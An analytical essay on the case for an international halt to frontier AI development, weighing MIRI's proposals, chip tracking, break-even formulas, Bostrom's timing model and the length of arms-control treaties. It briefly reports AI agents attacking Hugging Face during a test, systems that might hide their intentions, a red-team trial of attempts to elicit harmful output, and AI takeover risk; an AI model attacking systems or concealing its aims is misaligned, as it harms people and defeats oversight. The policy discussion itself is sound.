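Barnett thinks that widespread proliferation of chips might be effectively irreversible. This seems too strong, because AI chips are typically in use for only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues. If governments gained control of production later, most of the untracked chips would eventually wear out or become obsolete. The spread of chip factories would be more serious, since a country with its own factories could keep making chips for many years, but factories are likely to spread slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an advanced country would probably take more than a decade to reproduce the present supply chain.

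A halt would become much harder to enforce if somebody trained a dangerous model before it began. Training such a model might take 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few could run it. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. Governments would then have to monitor every small cluster that could run the model. Barnett counts models that could greatly speed up AI research as dangerous, so a dangerous model could be trained some time before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a reason to stop before AI reaches that level of capability, but whether that means stopping this year depends on how close the level is.

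### What could make a later halt easier

Verification should improve with time. Inspectors now need physical access to chips, and Barnett says the devices for monitoring chips remotely must advance beyond prototypes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing on-chip controls good enough to deter a capable government from cheating would take two to five years. With such controls, countries might verify a halt without moving chips into declared facilities. A halt in 2031 could therefore be cheaper and less intrusive than one today, if someone develops these tools and manufacturers build them into chips.

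The political obstacles could also shrink. Neither the United States nor China wants such a treaty now, so nobody could enforce one, however easy the chips are to find. Barnett considers five of his fifteen obstacles almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. Three of the reversible ones are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspection, and a lack of credible deterrence. Job losses or crimes committed with AI could turn the public against further development, although people may also come to depend on AI and resist any limits. Further incidents like those of summer 2026 would give governments more evidence.

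Delay could therefore improve the chance of a successful halt even while enforcement becomes harder. Suppose governments have a 5% chance of agreeing to a halt this year, and a 90% chance of being able to enforce it if they do. The chance of success is 4.5%. If five more years of evidence raised the chance of agreement to 40%, and the spread of chips reduced the chance of enforcement to 50%, the chance of success would be 20%, assuming that nobody had built dangerous AI in the meantime. These numbers are made up. MIRI could accept them and still campaign for a halt today, since the campaign might be what raises the chance of agreement.

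Illegal research might also become more difficult. Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that new ideas may get harder to find, the best methods may stay secret inside companies, and people working outside the law may lack the chips they need for experiments.

### Building the off switch and using it

Barnett and Scher's May 2025 research agenda gives the views of MIRI's governance team, not of MIRI as a whole. They would build the off switch first and use it for a halt "at some point in the future". They thought there was too little agreement for a halt at the time, so they mainly asked that humanity "preserve the option to halt". Governments could also use parts of the switch against terrorists or a single runaway AI system.

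They also left much of the design open, including whether a US president could legally halt AI development tomorrow, who should control the switch, when to use it, and how far AI could spread before the switch stopped working. The draft treaty, which came six months later, answers some of these questions. It also includes a possible six-stage path to adoption that begins with joint declarations, chip tracking and research on verification. Negotiations over training limits start only in the third stage.

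In a similar 2026 paper, Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring devices, following AI's capabilities and starting diplomacy with China. He says explicitly that this is not a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, describe their plan as one that assumes AI development stops soon. They think plans for a later stop would be harder to carry out and would restrict personal freedom more.

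Whether it is enough to build the switch depends on which obstacles it would remove.

| What makes a later halt harder | What building the off switch would do |
|---|---|
| Chips spread to owners nobody tracks | Governments track sales and require new chips to report their location |
| More countries learn to make AI chips | Export controls on manufacturing equipment slow this down |
| Rivals do not trust each other's monitoring | Research and trial inspections make monitoring more reliable |
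| Dangerous AI needs less and less compute | Very little, because research continues |
| Somebody trains a dangerous model | Reporting rules may give a warning but do not prevent it |
| The economy comes to depend on AI | Nothing |

The off switch works best against the spread of hardware, the threat that depends least on when superintelligence arrives. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2070 therefore has a good reason to start tracking chips now, which would cost far less than a halt. The switch does little about better AI methods. Barnett considers progress in methods almost impossible to reverse, but none of his five recommendations limits research.

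Short of a halt, governments could leave large training runs legal and restrict only the research that most threatens enforcement, such as methods for training across scattered sites. They could also make companies guard their training methods more closely, which Barnett and Scher already want. A halt would still become harder to enforce, though more slowly, because the companies would keep improving their methods in private.

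Building the switch also takes time, so the date matters here too. Barnett and Scher say their plans assume catastrophic AI is years or decades away, not centuries. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, secure chips will come too late. Governments that wanted a halt would have to start by putting inspectors in data centres and switching off whatever they could not check. If superintelligence is 25 years away, governments have time to build the switch, test it on each other's data centres and replace most of the world's AI chips with ones they can monitor before deciding whether to use the switch.

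## How likely early arrival must be to justify the cost

Governments that could halt AI development today could also wait five years and halt it then. Waiting would avoid five years of the halt's costs, but AI might cross the dangerous threshold in the meantime, or the spread of chips and better methods might make a halt unworkable. Comparing these risks with the savings shows how likely an early arrival must be before halting now is worth the cost.

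### A break-even formula

Suppose governments must choose between halting now and halting in s years, and that both halts would end on the same date. Gains and losses are in years of present human welfare, where one year means all the good that everyone alive gets from a year of life. The other quantities are:

- a, the chance that a halt works once governments order it
- H, the near-term arrival probability, or the chance that AI crosses the dangerous threshold within the s years
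- d, the chance that the delay makes a workable halt impossible even though AI has not crossed the threshold
- p, the chance of catastrophe without a working halt
- q, the chance of catastrophe with one
- L, the loss if the catastrophe happens
- c, the net cost of each year of the halt

If governments halt now, the halt works with probability a and lowers the risk from p to q. The chance of catastrophe is

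p − a × (p − q)

If they wait, the later halt helps only if AI has not yet crossed the threshold, the delay has not made a halt impossible, and the halt then works. The chance of catastrophe is

p − a × (1 − H) × (1 − d) × (p − q)

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the amount by which halting now reduces the risk:

a × [1 − (1 − H)(1 − d)] × (p − q) = a × [H + (1 − H)d] × (p − q)

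Multiplying this by L gives the expected loss that halting now avoids. It costs s extra years at c a year, so halting now is better if

a × [H + (1 − H)d] × (p − q) × L > c × s

The part in square brackets is the chance that a halt in s years would come too late. The median arrival date does not appear in the formula.

### What the formula gives

This example uses a delay of five years, a 50% chance that a halt works, and a loss of 50 years of present welfare, which is about right if everyone dies and would otherwise have lived another 50 years on average. These numbers and the costs and risks below are invented.

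Someone who largely shares MIRI's view might think a working halt would lower the chance of catastrophe by 80 percentage points. If each year of the halt loses 2% of a year's welfare, the five years lose 0.1 years of welfare. The left side is 20 times the bracket (0.5 × 0.8 × 50 = 20), so halting now is worthwhile if the bracket exceeds 0.1 / 20, or 0.5%. The table gives this break-even figure for smaller reductions in risk and for a larger loss of welfare.

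| Reduction in risk from a working halt (p − q) | Break-even if c is 2% of a year's welfare | Break-even if c is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 points | 2% | 10% |
| 5 points | 8% | 40% |
| 1 point | 40% | No probability is high enough |

Ord's forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* puts H at about 20%. That is high enough to justify a halt in both columns if the halt removes 80 or 20 points of risk, but only in the lower-cost column if it removes 5.

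With H at 2%, and no chance that delay ruins a later halt, halting now is clearly worthwhile only in the top left case. If five years of delay instead have a 10% chance of making a halt impossible, the bracketed term becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10, or about 12%. This exceeds both figures in the first two rows and the lower figure in the third. More than four-fifths of the 12% comes from the risk of losing the ability to enforce a halt. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive soon can therefore still have good reason to halt now, but only if they believe that delay would damage enforcement.

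### Assumptions that could change the answer

The formula uses the same a for both halts, but if monitoring tools improved during the five years, a later halt might have a 70% chance of working, against 50% today. With d at zero, halting now would then reduce the risk only if H were above about 29%, and H would have to be higher still to justify any cost.

It also uses the same q, although halting now would give alignment researchers five more years before the halt ended. The extra time might help them, or they might learn more from the better models that companies would have built without a halt. Governments that wait could also learn something, such as proof that alignment is easy, that makes them cancel the later halt and avoid its whole cost.

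A halt looks worst in the cases where superintelligence would have arrived early and gone well. People would have had its benefits many years sooner without the halt, and the left side of the formula doesn't include that loss. Such cases are rare if p is 90%, but if p is 10%, nine out of ten early arrivals go well, so c has to include a large amount for the benefits people would miss.

### What belongs in the cost

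Since c is a net cost, any harm that a halt prevents reduces it, including cyberattacks by newer models and unwanted job losses. If someone thinks new models already do more harm than good, then for them c is negative, and they should support a halt however far off superintelligence is. But most economists expect large benefits from better AI, so for them c is positive.

The economic loss matters less than it may seem to, because people value being alive much more than what they buy. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses American figures to value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. By his figures, and with a common assumption about how much less extra money matters to people who have more, giving up 2% of a year's welfare is like giving up about 11% of consumption. Giving up 10% of welfare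 is like giving up more than a third of consumption. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity during the pandemic, according to Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). People in poor countries need the money more, so the same percentage loss would hurt them more.

MIRI's halt would leave present AI in use, so the loss is only what newer models would have added, which could still be large. If they would have raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, people would have been 46% richer after five years than under the halt. The gap would persist after the halt ended. If the gap lasted another twenty years, the total loss would be nearly one year of present welfare, on the same assumptions as before. This makes c almost 20%, and the break-even figure rises to about 4.5% if a halt removes 80 percentage points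 of risk and to more than 70% if it removes 5.

Medicine could matter more than income. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.75% of humanity a year. If newer AI could prevent one death in twenty, and each person saved lived another twenty years, humanity would lose about 0.75% of a year's welfare for each year without it. AI might not save lives that quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and reach patients around the world. Science that has no immediate use is harder to value, but its eventual benefits belong in c too.

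Governments would also have to pay for inspectors, monitoring equipment and intelligence work. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that agree to pause. Each complies only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than the country gains from cooperating. In his example, doubling the cost of monitoring makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, a cheater could catch up faster, so monitoring has to improve. Gan took several of his inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he does not offer them as estimates of what real countries could do.

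The political costs are the hardest to estimate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to publicize the danger, lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. He warns that the system for enforcing a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism, and that accusations of cheating could start a conflict. An exemption for national security could move AI into the military, where the public has less oversight. A recession might make people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

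Even a small chance of such an outcome can make up most of c. If enforcement added a 0.1% yearly chance of a war that destroyed ten years' worth of present human welfare, c would rise by one percentage point. A halt might also reduce the chance of war by ending a race between the United States and China, so it isn't obvious whether accounting for war would raise or lower c. Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, which the formula leaves out because it assumes that both halts end on the same date.

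### Economic models of the gamble

Economists have mostly studied the simpler choice of whether to use a dangerous AI at all. In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Because a year of life is worth six years' consumption, that chance is as bad for people as losing 6% of their consumption. The growth is worth more, so they should use the AI. If the yearly chance is 2%, it is as bad as losing 12%, and they should shut the AI down immediately. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

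How long people should keep taking the 1% annual risk depends on their risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If their risk aversion is 1, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

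Jones also calculated the largest one-time risk of extinction that people should accept in exchange for a powerful AI.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is above 1, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. This limit does not apply to longer lives, which are also the same kind of benefit that extinction takes away. That is why the acceptable risk rises so much in the last column.

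Jones derives these cutoffs by comparing using the AI with never using it, so they aren't an argument against a temporary halt. A society willing to take a 29% risk to get AI would still do better to wait a few years if that reduced the risk to 5%. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025 he corrected a coding error and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

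*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) includes the choice of when to build AGI. In the model, people should wait until another year of safety work would lower the risk from AGI by no more than that year's risk of some other catastrophe. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept still more risk, which is a reason not to leave the decision to AI companies.

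*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, another paper by Gan (2026), gives rough estimates of both the downsides and the benefits of slowing down. In it, a company that develops AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Under a slower plan, the company first uses all its compute for safety research and then repeats the development it would have done at full speed, which cuts the risk to 8%. Its compute doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it can follow the same path with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use much of the rest for safety.

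This deprives customers of 13% of the value they would have received from the company's AI over five years, including all the value from the first two. That is a small loss compared with a 67-point reduction in risk. But Gan's result depends heavily on how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody has measured. In his scenario, if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, keeping the monthly risk below his limit requires delaying development by more than a year. MIRI is much more pessimistic about alignment research than Gan, so it would expect a short delay to reduce the risk by far less.

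Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and considers how much they should spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year for a decade is justified in most of his scenarios, and the average across his simulations is above 8%. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also found that society spends far too little on AI safety. These results support large sacrifices only to the extent that the sacrifices reduce the risk. Jones finds that spending nothing can be right if the risk is low and the spending ineffective.

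### Bostrom's case for not waiting long

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for a fatal disease. Everyone alive will otherwise die, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. His main calculations count only the interests of people who already exist.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

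(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. But MIRI does not want people to give up superintelligence forever, so the more relevant comparison is between launching now and launching later.

Bostrom makes this comparison too. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence, which he sets at 1/40, and m₁ afterwards, which he sets at 1/1,400. The launch date that gives existing people the longest expected lives is

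t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years from now, or today if the formula gives zero or less. Some results are:

| Risk today | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait about 7 months |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9 years | Wait 4 years |
| 90% | Wait 26 years | Wait 15 years | Wait 5 years |

Even a calculation that counts only existing people can recommend waiting for decades, given a high enough estimate of the danger. The recommended wait is longest when the risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly but steadily, which is fairly close to what MIRI expects. The wait is shorter if safety work is very slow, because waiting then achieves little while people keep dying, or if it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low enough to proceed.

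Other assumptions change the length of the waits but not this pattern. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens them, because the extra centuries of life count for less. The waits become shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than it is now, or if society gives priority to the worst off, who are often old or ill and cannot wait. Not all of Bostrom's older readers agree with him. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent.

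Bostrom's valuation can also go into the break-even formula, with the loss L set to 1,400 years. If halting now delays a successful superintelligence by five years, about 3.75% of people die before it can save them, and each loses 1,400 years. The bracket must then exceed about 9% to justify a halt that removes 80 percentage points of risk. If the halt removes only 5 points, no probability of early arrival is high enough. Someone could therefore accept everything Bostrom hopes for from superintelligence and still support a halt at Ord's 20%, provided they also accepted MIRI's view of the danger.

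His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly to AGI, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety work to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. This is a good argument for a late pause if developers know when to begin it and can study the system safely. But nobody knows where the dangerous threshold is, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any deployment. If AI can become impossible to stop while developers are still testing it, a pause between testing and deployment comes too late.

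Bostrom does not present this as his overall view. Under the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct approach. In the introduction to another online copy, he says he had planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

### Counting future generations

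Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Someone who counts those lives should use a much larger L. If L is 5,000 years of present welfare instead of 50, every figure in the break-even table is divided by 100. For a halt that removes 5 points of risk, the 8% and 40% become 0.08% and 0.4%. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that counting future lives could justify a very long delay if it made extinction less likely.

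But future generations can also lose from a halt. Suppose each year of it adds a 0.01% chance of a permanent dictatorship that destroys half the value of the future. This expected loss grows in proportion to L, so however many future people there might be, the break-even for the 5-point halt never falls below 1%, which is still low. For someone who cares mainly about the distant future, the ordinary losses from slower growth therefore hardly matter, and the main comparison is between the chance that a halt prevents extinction and the chance that it does permanent damage.

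When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk of extinction falls toward zero if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because everyone in all future generations would live longer. This result again assumes that the alternative to AI now is no AI ever. If people can get the same longer lives a few decades later at less risk, valuing the future is a strong reason to wait.

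### The dispute over a 10% risk

MIRI's supporters often say that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, objects that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not argue for this. In a Twitter review soon after the book appeared, he wrote that its proposal was extremely unlikely to happen, might do harm if governments carried it out badly, and distracted people from more practical measures.

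In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that a race to superintelligence ends well only if several doubtful assumptions are all true, such as that progress will be gradual and companies will be careful. He found it hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them hold, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin, more risk than anyone would accept when putting their family on a plane.

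MacAskill replied that Yudkowsky and Soares do not argue for a "10% chance of ruin", and that he had not criticised that claim. He said a person could logically believe in a 10% risk and think that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he knew nobody who held both views. He has put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%. At that level, he favours doing many things that each help a little, including some that would slow AI down at the critical time. He agreed that the ability to slow development later would be extremely valuable.

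In a later conversation that he quoted under the post, Bensinger said MIRI cared far more about agreement on monitoring compute, and on the possible need for a halt, than about whether the risk was 20–50% or much higher. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who took part, accepted that these weaker claims mattered most for decisions. But he said critics could fairly respond to the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, because the book emphasised it.

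With the earlier values for the other quantities, a halt that eliminated a 10% risk would be worthwhile if the bracket exceeded 4% at the lower cost or 20% at the higher one. Bensinger is therefore right that a 10% risk can be enough. But p should be the risk that remains if governments do the best they can without a halt. If MacAskill's other measures would reduce it from 10% to 5%, a halt can remove at most 5 points, and the break-even figures double to 8% and 40%. This correction could decide whether a halt is worthwhile when the initial risk is 10%. Someone who thinks ruin is nearly certain can ignore it, because halving a 90% risk still leaves 45 points for a halt to remove.

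MacAskill also leans slightly toward thinking that faster progress now would be good, though he often changes his mind. It could slow the later, more dangerous stages and alert society to the problem sooner. If that is right, halting now would not reduce the risk, p − q would be zero or negative, and even certainty that superintelligence was about to arrive would not justify a halt. Forecasts of its arrival therefore can't settle this part of his disagreement with MIRI. He also doubts that governments will ever agree to a halt. The formula doesn't include that doubt, because a is the chance that a halt works after governments have ordered it, but the doubt does affect whether campaigning for a halt is worthwhile.

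### Why the median date matters so little

Two people could both put the median arrival date of superintelligence at 2050 while one sees a 20% chance that it arrives within five years and the other sees a 2% chance. If a halt would remove 5 percentage points of risk at the lower cost, and delay would not affect enforcement, the first person should want a halt now and the second should wait. The first person should still want a halt now if they moved their median to 2080 but kept the 20% estimate.

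The choice of five years is not very important either. If AI has a small and roughly constant chance h of crossing the threshold each year, H is about h × s. With d at zero, s cancels out, and halting now is better when

h > c / [a × (p − q) × L]

With the original values for a and L, the yearly chance of superintelligence arriving must be above 0.1% to justify a halt that sacrifices little and removes 80 percentage points of risk. It must be above 8% to justify a halt that sacrifices a lot and removes 5 points. Someone who expects the yearly chance to be negligible for twenty years and then rise should wait to halt until the chance is about to pass the break-even level, as long as a halt will still be possible then.

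For people who share MIRI's view of the danger, most disagreements about timelines don't affect whether a halt is justified. The break-even figures of 0.5% and 2.5% are well below Ord's 20% and the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of the chance of early arrival. That chance matters more to people who think the risk is lower. If a halt would reduce the risk by only 5 points, the break-even is between 8% and 40%, a range in which well-informed forecasters disagree. Someone certain that superintelligence is sixty years away has an H of zero, and can justify halting now only by showing that five more years of delay would seriously damage the chance of a later halt, or that new AI does more harm than good even without superintelligence.

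## How long a halt must last and how it could end

A halt that begins today has to last until people can build superintelligence safely. If that takes forty years, the halt must last until 2066, whether superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030 or in 2060. Governments would need the halt for 36 of those years with a 2030 arrival, but only for the last six with a 2060 arrival, because researchers could work on alignment for the first 34 years without one.

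### Conditions for lifting a halt

Scher and colleagues intend their draft treaty to stay in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They leave the exact conditions open, but suggest several, including an alignment field that has solved relevant problems for years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would prepare for a long halt that leaders could end early. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, they expect leaders would want years to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power.

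*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending once its purpose was achieved. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country may leave. Finke recommends a five-year first stage, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the member countries could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as an outsider catching up.

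The two plans differ most when governments disagree about whether AI has become safe. MIRI's halt is meant to continue in that case, while Finke's can lapse after five or seven years. Anyone who thinks alignment will take decades should find Finke's halt too weak, but a government unsure of the danger might not sign anything stronger.

Conditions for ending a halt are also hard to write. One possible condition is an AI system that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours on such attempts, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. But in an open challenge, several people did so within five days.

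### Smarter humans as the way out

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a halt can last forever. In the book's online supplement, under *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they predict that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that somebody would get around the ban. Studying today's models to make them safer could help researchers find those cheaper ways, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to learn how to build more efficient AIs long before learning how to align them. They also think a permanent halt would be wrong, because it would probably require draconian control over what people think and do, and because they want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars.

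Yudkowsky and Soares would use the halt to make some people much more intelligent through biotechnology, and have those people solve alignment. They explain why under *Why would making humans smarter help?*. Alchemists sincerely believed they were close to making gold, and Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers are just as unable to tell a real solution to alignment from one that only looks right. Most sciences can survive such mistakes, but the first attempt to align a superintelligence has to work. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and people somewhat more capable than Einstein might learn to expect a solution to work only when it would.

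They argue that an AI able to do the same job would be dangerous, whereas modestly enhanced humans would still have human emotions and motives. They admit that a group of enhanced researchers might try to seize power. To reduce that risk, they would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and give them a well-designed institution to work in.

MIRI's documents differ on what should end a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability, according to a footnote quoted in a forum discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt after a strong record of alignment research, without requiring people to become smarter first. Waiting for people to become smarter could add decades to the halt.

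### How realistic enhancement looks

Yudkowsky and Soares present the plan as the most promising of several options, but call it "very uncertain" whether it would work. Their optimism comes from conversations with biotechnology researchers, and they say they are not experts themselves. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), an essay on human intelligence amplification, bases its case partly on deference to Yudkowsky and partly on a thought experiment. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a coincidence if the present level were the best one. This is a reason to expect that enhancement would help, but not that anyone can do it.

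The enhancement would have to be large. *HIA and X-risk part 2* discusses gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. Some companies already help parents choose among embryos by testing for genetic variants associated with intelligence, but the expected gain is only a few points. Anything much larger would probably require editing many genes at once or a method nobody has yet demonstrated in people.

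Estimates of how long this would take are little better than guesses. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* thought the technology might be five to eight years away, after which the children would need a few decades to grow up. The commenter also claimed that existing human genes could in principle produce a person with a predicted IQ of about 1,700. Nobody has tested such predictions anywhere near that range, so the commenter may be too optimistic about the timeline as well.

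Even on that guess, the halt would last decades. If the first children were born between 2031 and 2034 and began research at 25, they would start between 2056 and 2059. Yudkowsky and Soares say that many enhanced researchers would need "years or decades" to solve alignment. Ten years of work would take them to the late 2060s, about forty years from now. Enhancing adults would be much faster, but no one has a proven way to do it.

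The law is another obstacle. Many countries have long banned editing genes that children inherit, and China arrested a researcher who had done it. Governments might have to lift these bans before gene editing could help end a halt on AI development.

### A halt that leaks

Some progress would probably continue during a halt, through secret projects or research that inspectors missed. Suppose AI would cross the dangerous threshold in T years without a halt, the halt lasts M years, and progress leaks through at a fraction k of its normal speed. By the end, AI has made kM years' worth of normal progress. If that is less than T, AI has not yet crossed the threshold, and the halt has delayed the crossing by

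(1 − k) × M

years. If kM is more than T, AI crosses the threshold during the halt, after T/k years, and the delay is only

T/k − T = T × (1/k − 1)

The delay gained is always the smaller of these two figures. The table gives it for a halt of thirty years.

| Years to the threshold without a halt | Delay if k = 0.1 | Delay if k = 0.25 | Delay if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 years | 6 years | 2 years |
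| 5 | 27 years | 15 years | 5 years |
| 15 | 27 years | 22.5 years | 15 years |
| 40 | 27 years | 22.5 years | 15 years |

With k at 0.25, a threshold 5 years away is delayed by 15 years, so AI crosses it in year 20, while the halt is still in force. A threshold 40 years away is delayed by 22.5 years. A leaky halt therefore causes a longer delay when the threshold is further away, but the delay stops growing once the threshold is more than kM years away (7.5 years in this case).

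The date also determines how strict the halt must be. If people need 40 years to find a safe way to build superintelligence and the threshold is 5 years away, progress must slow to an eighth of its normal speed (5/40). If the threshold is 20 years away, half speed is enough. Either way, the halt has to last the full 40 years.

Nobody has measured k, and it would depend on what governments restricted. It would be higher under a limit on training compute alone than under MIRI's treaty, which also restricts research. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, predicts that a long pause would dramatically slow the improvement of algorithms as money and talent moved to other industries. But k could rise over the decades as chips and methods spread.

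### Spending political will too early

If the threshold is forty years away, a thirty-year halt delays it by 22.5 years, to around 2089, whether governments start now or in 2058. But a halt that starts now ends in 2056, leaving more than thirty years of unrestricted progress before AI crosses the threshold. Governments would need a second halt for those years, and might not have the will for it. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help.

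An early halt could also make a later one easier, since the inspectors and agreements would already exist. Waiting until the last moment to halt may be unwise. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that developers close to the goal are certain to lose profit if they stop, while catastrophe is uncertain if they continue, so they will be tempted to persuade themselves that the risk is small. This is a good reason to halt some time before the threshold, but it doesn't obviously justify halting thirty years before.

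### How long such agreements last

Judging from the record of arms control, thirty years is a reasonable guess for the longest a halt could last. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, began in 1972 and had no end date. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against terrorists and rogue states, not because the treaty had achieved its purpose. Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, before that treaty expired.

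Some arms control treaties have lasted for decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, although the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. A similar violation could defeat a halt on AI development, because a single hidden project might be enough to build superintelligence.

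AI Impacts also looked at technologies that people held back with ordinary laws and norms, and found that most of the evidence is for pauses of about fifty years. In the United States, for example, no nuclear power reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023, mainly because regulation made construction uneconomic. However, a country might expect to gain far more wealth from breaking a halt on AI than from building a new reactor, and software is easy to copy.

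### Whether a halt would become permanent

Critics also fear that a halt might never end. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett on MIRI's governance team) gave the fullest version of this argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research quickly, but countries turned a 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests into a lasting treaty. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.

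He expects the same for AI because no known method can prove that a new system is safe, especially one that might hide its intentions. Bostrom adds that people could keep postponing the launch, as a swimmer puts off getting into cold water. The officials in charge might also always be neither old nor sick, so they could wait a few more decades.

Matthew Barnett worries more about what a long halt would require. He thinks that as training becomes cheaper, only something like a worldwide police state could stop everyone from building AI. AI Impacts replies that countries have restrained several frightening technologies without a police state, and that even a police state lasts only if each generation comes to believe in it. The disagreement is partly about how long a halt would last. According to AI Impacts, Barnett accepts that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for fifty years. Yudkowsky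 and Soares share his worry about a permanent halt.

A fixed end date like Finke's would make the halt less likely to become permanent but more likely to end before anyone had solved alignment. Governments have to decide which outcome they fear more. For someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger, ending too early is far worse, because people can still lift a halt that has gone on too long.

### Lost benefits and lost investment

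Even a halt that ends on time could do lasting damage to the industry. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* notes that new technologies depend on investors' hopes. Capital would leave quickly after a ban and might return quickly. But students would choose other careers, and replacing that talent would take longer. People might then wait much longer than planned for the cures and wealth that a safe superintelligence could bring.

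Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, call "now or never" a false choice. They would continue medical research, with help from narrow AI, and suggest that dying people have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them. The last suggestion is speculative, since nobody has revived a preserved brain. Reed, summarising a podcast interview, reports the more practical reply that society could spend years learning to use existing models better. This would probably help less after a halt had lasted for decades.

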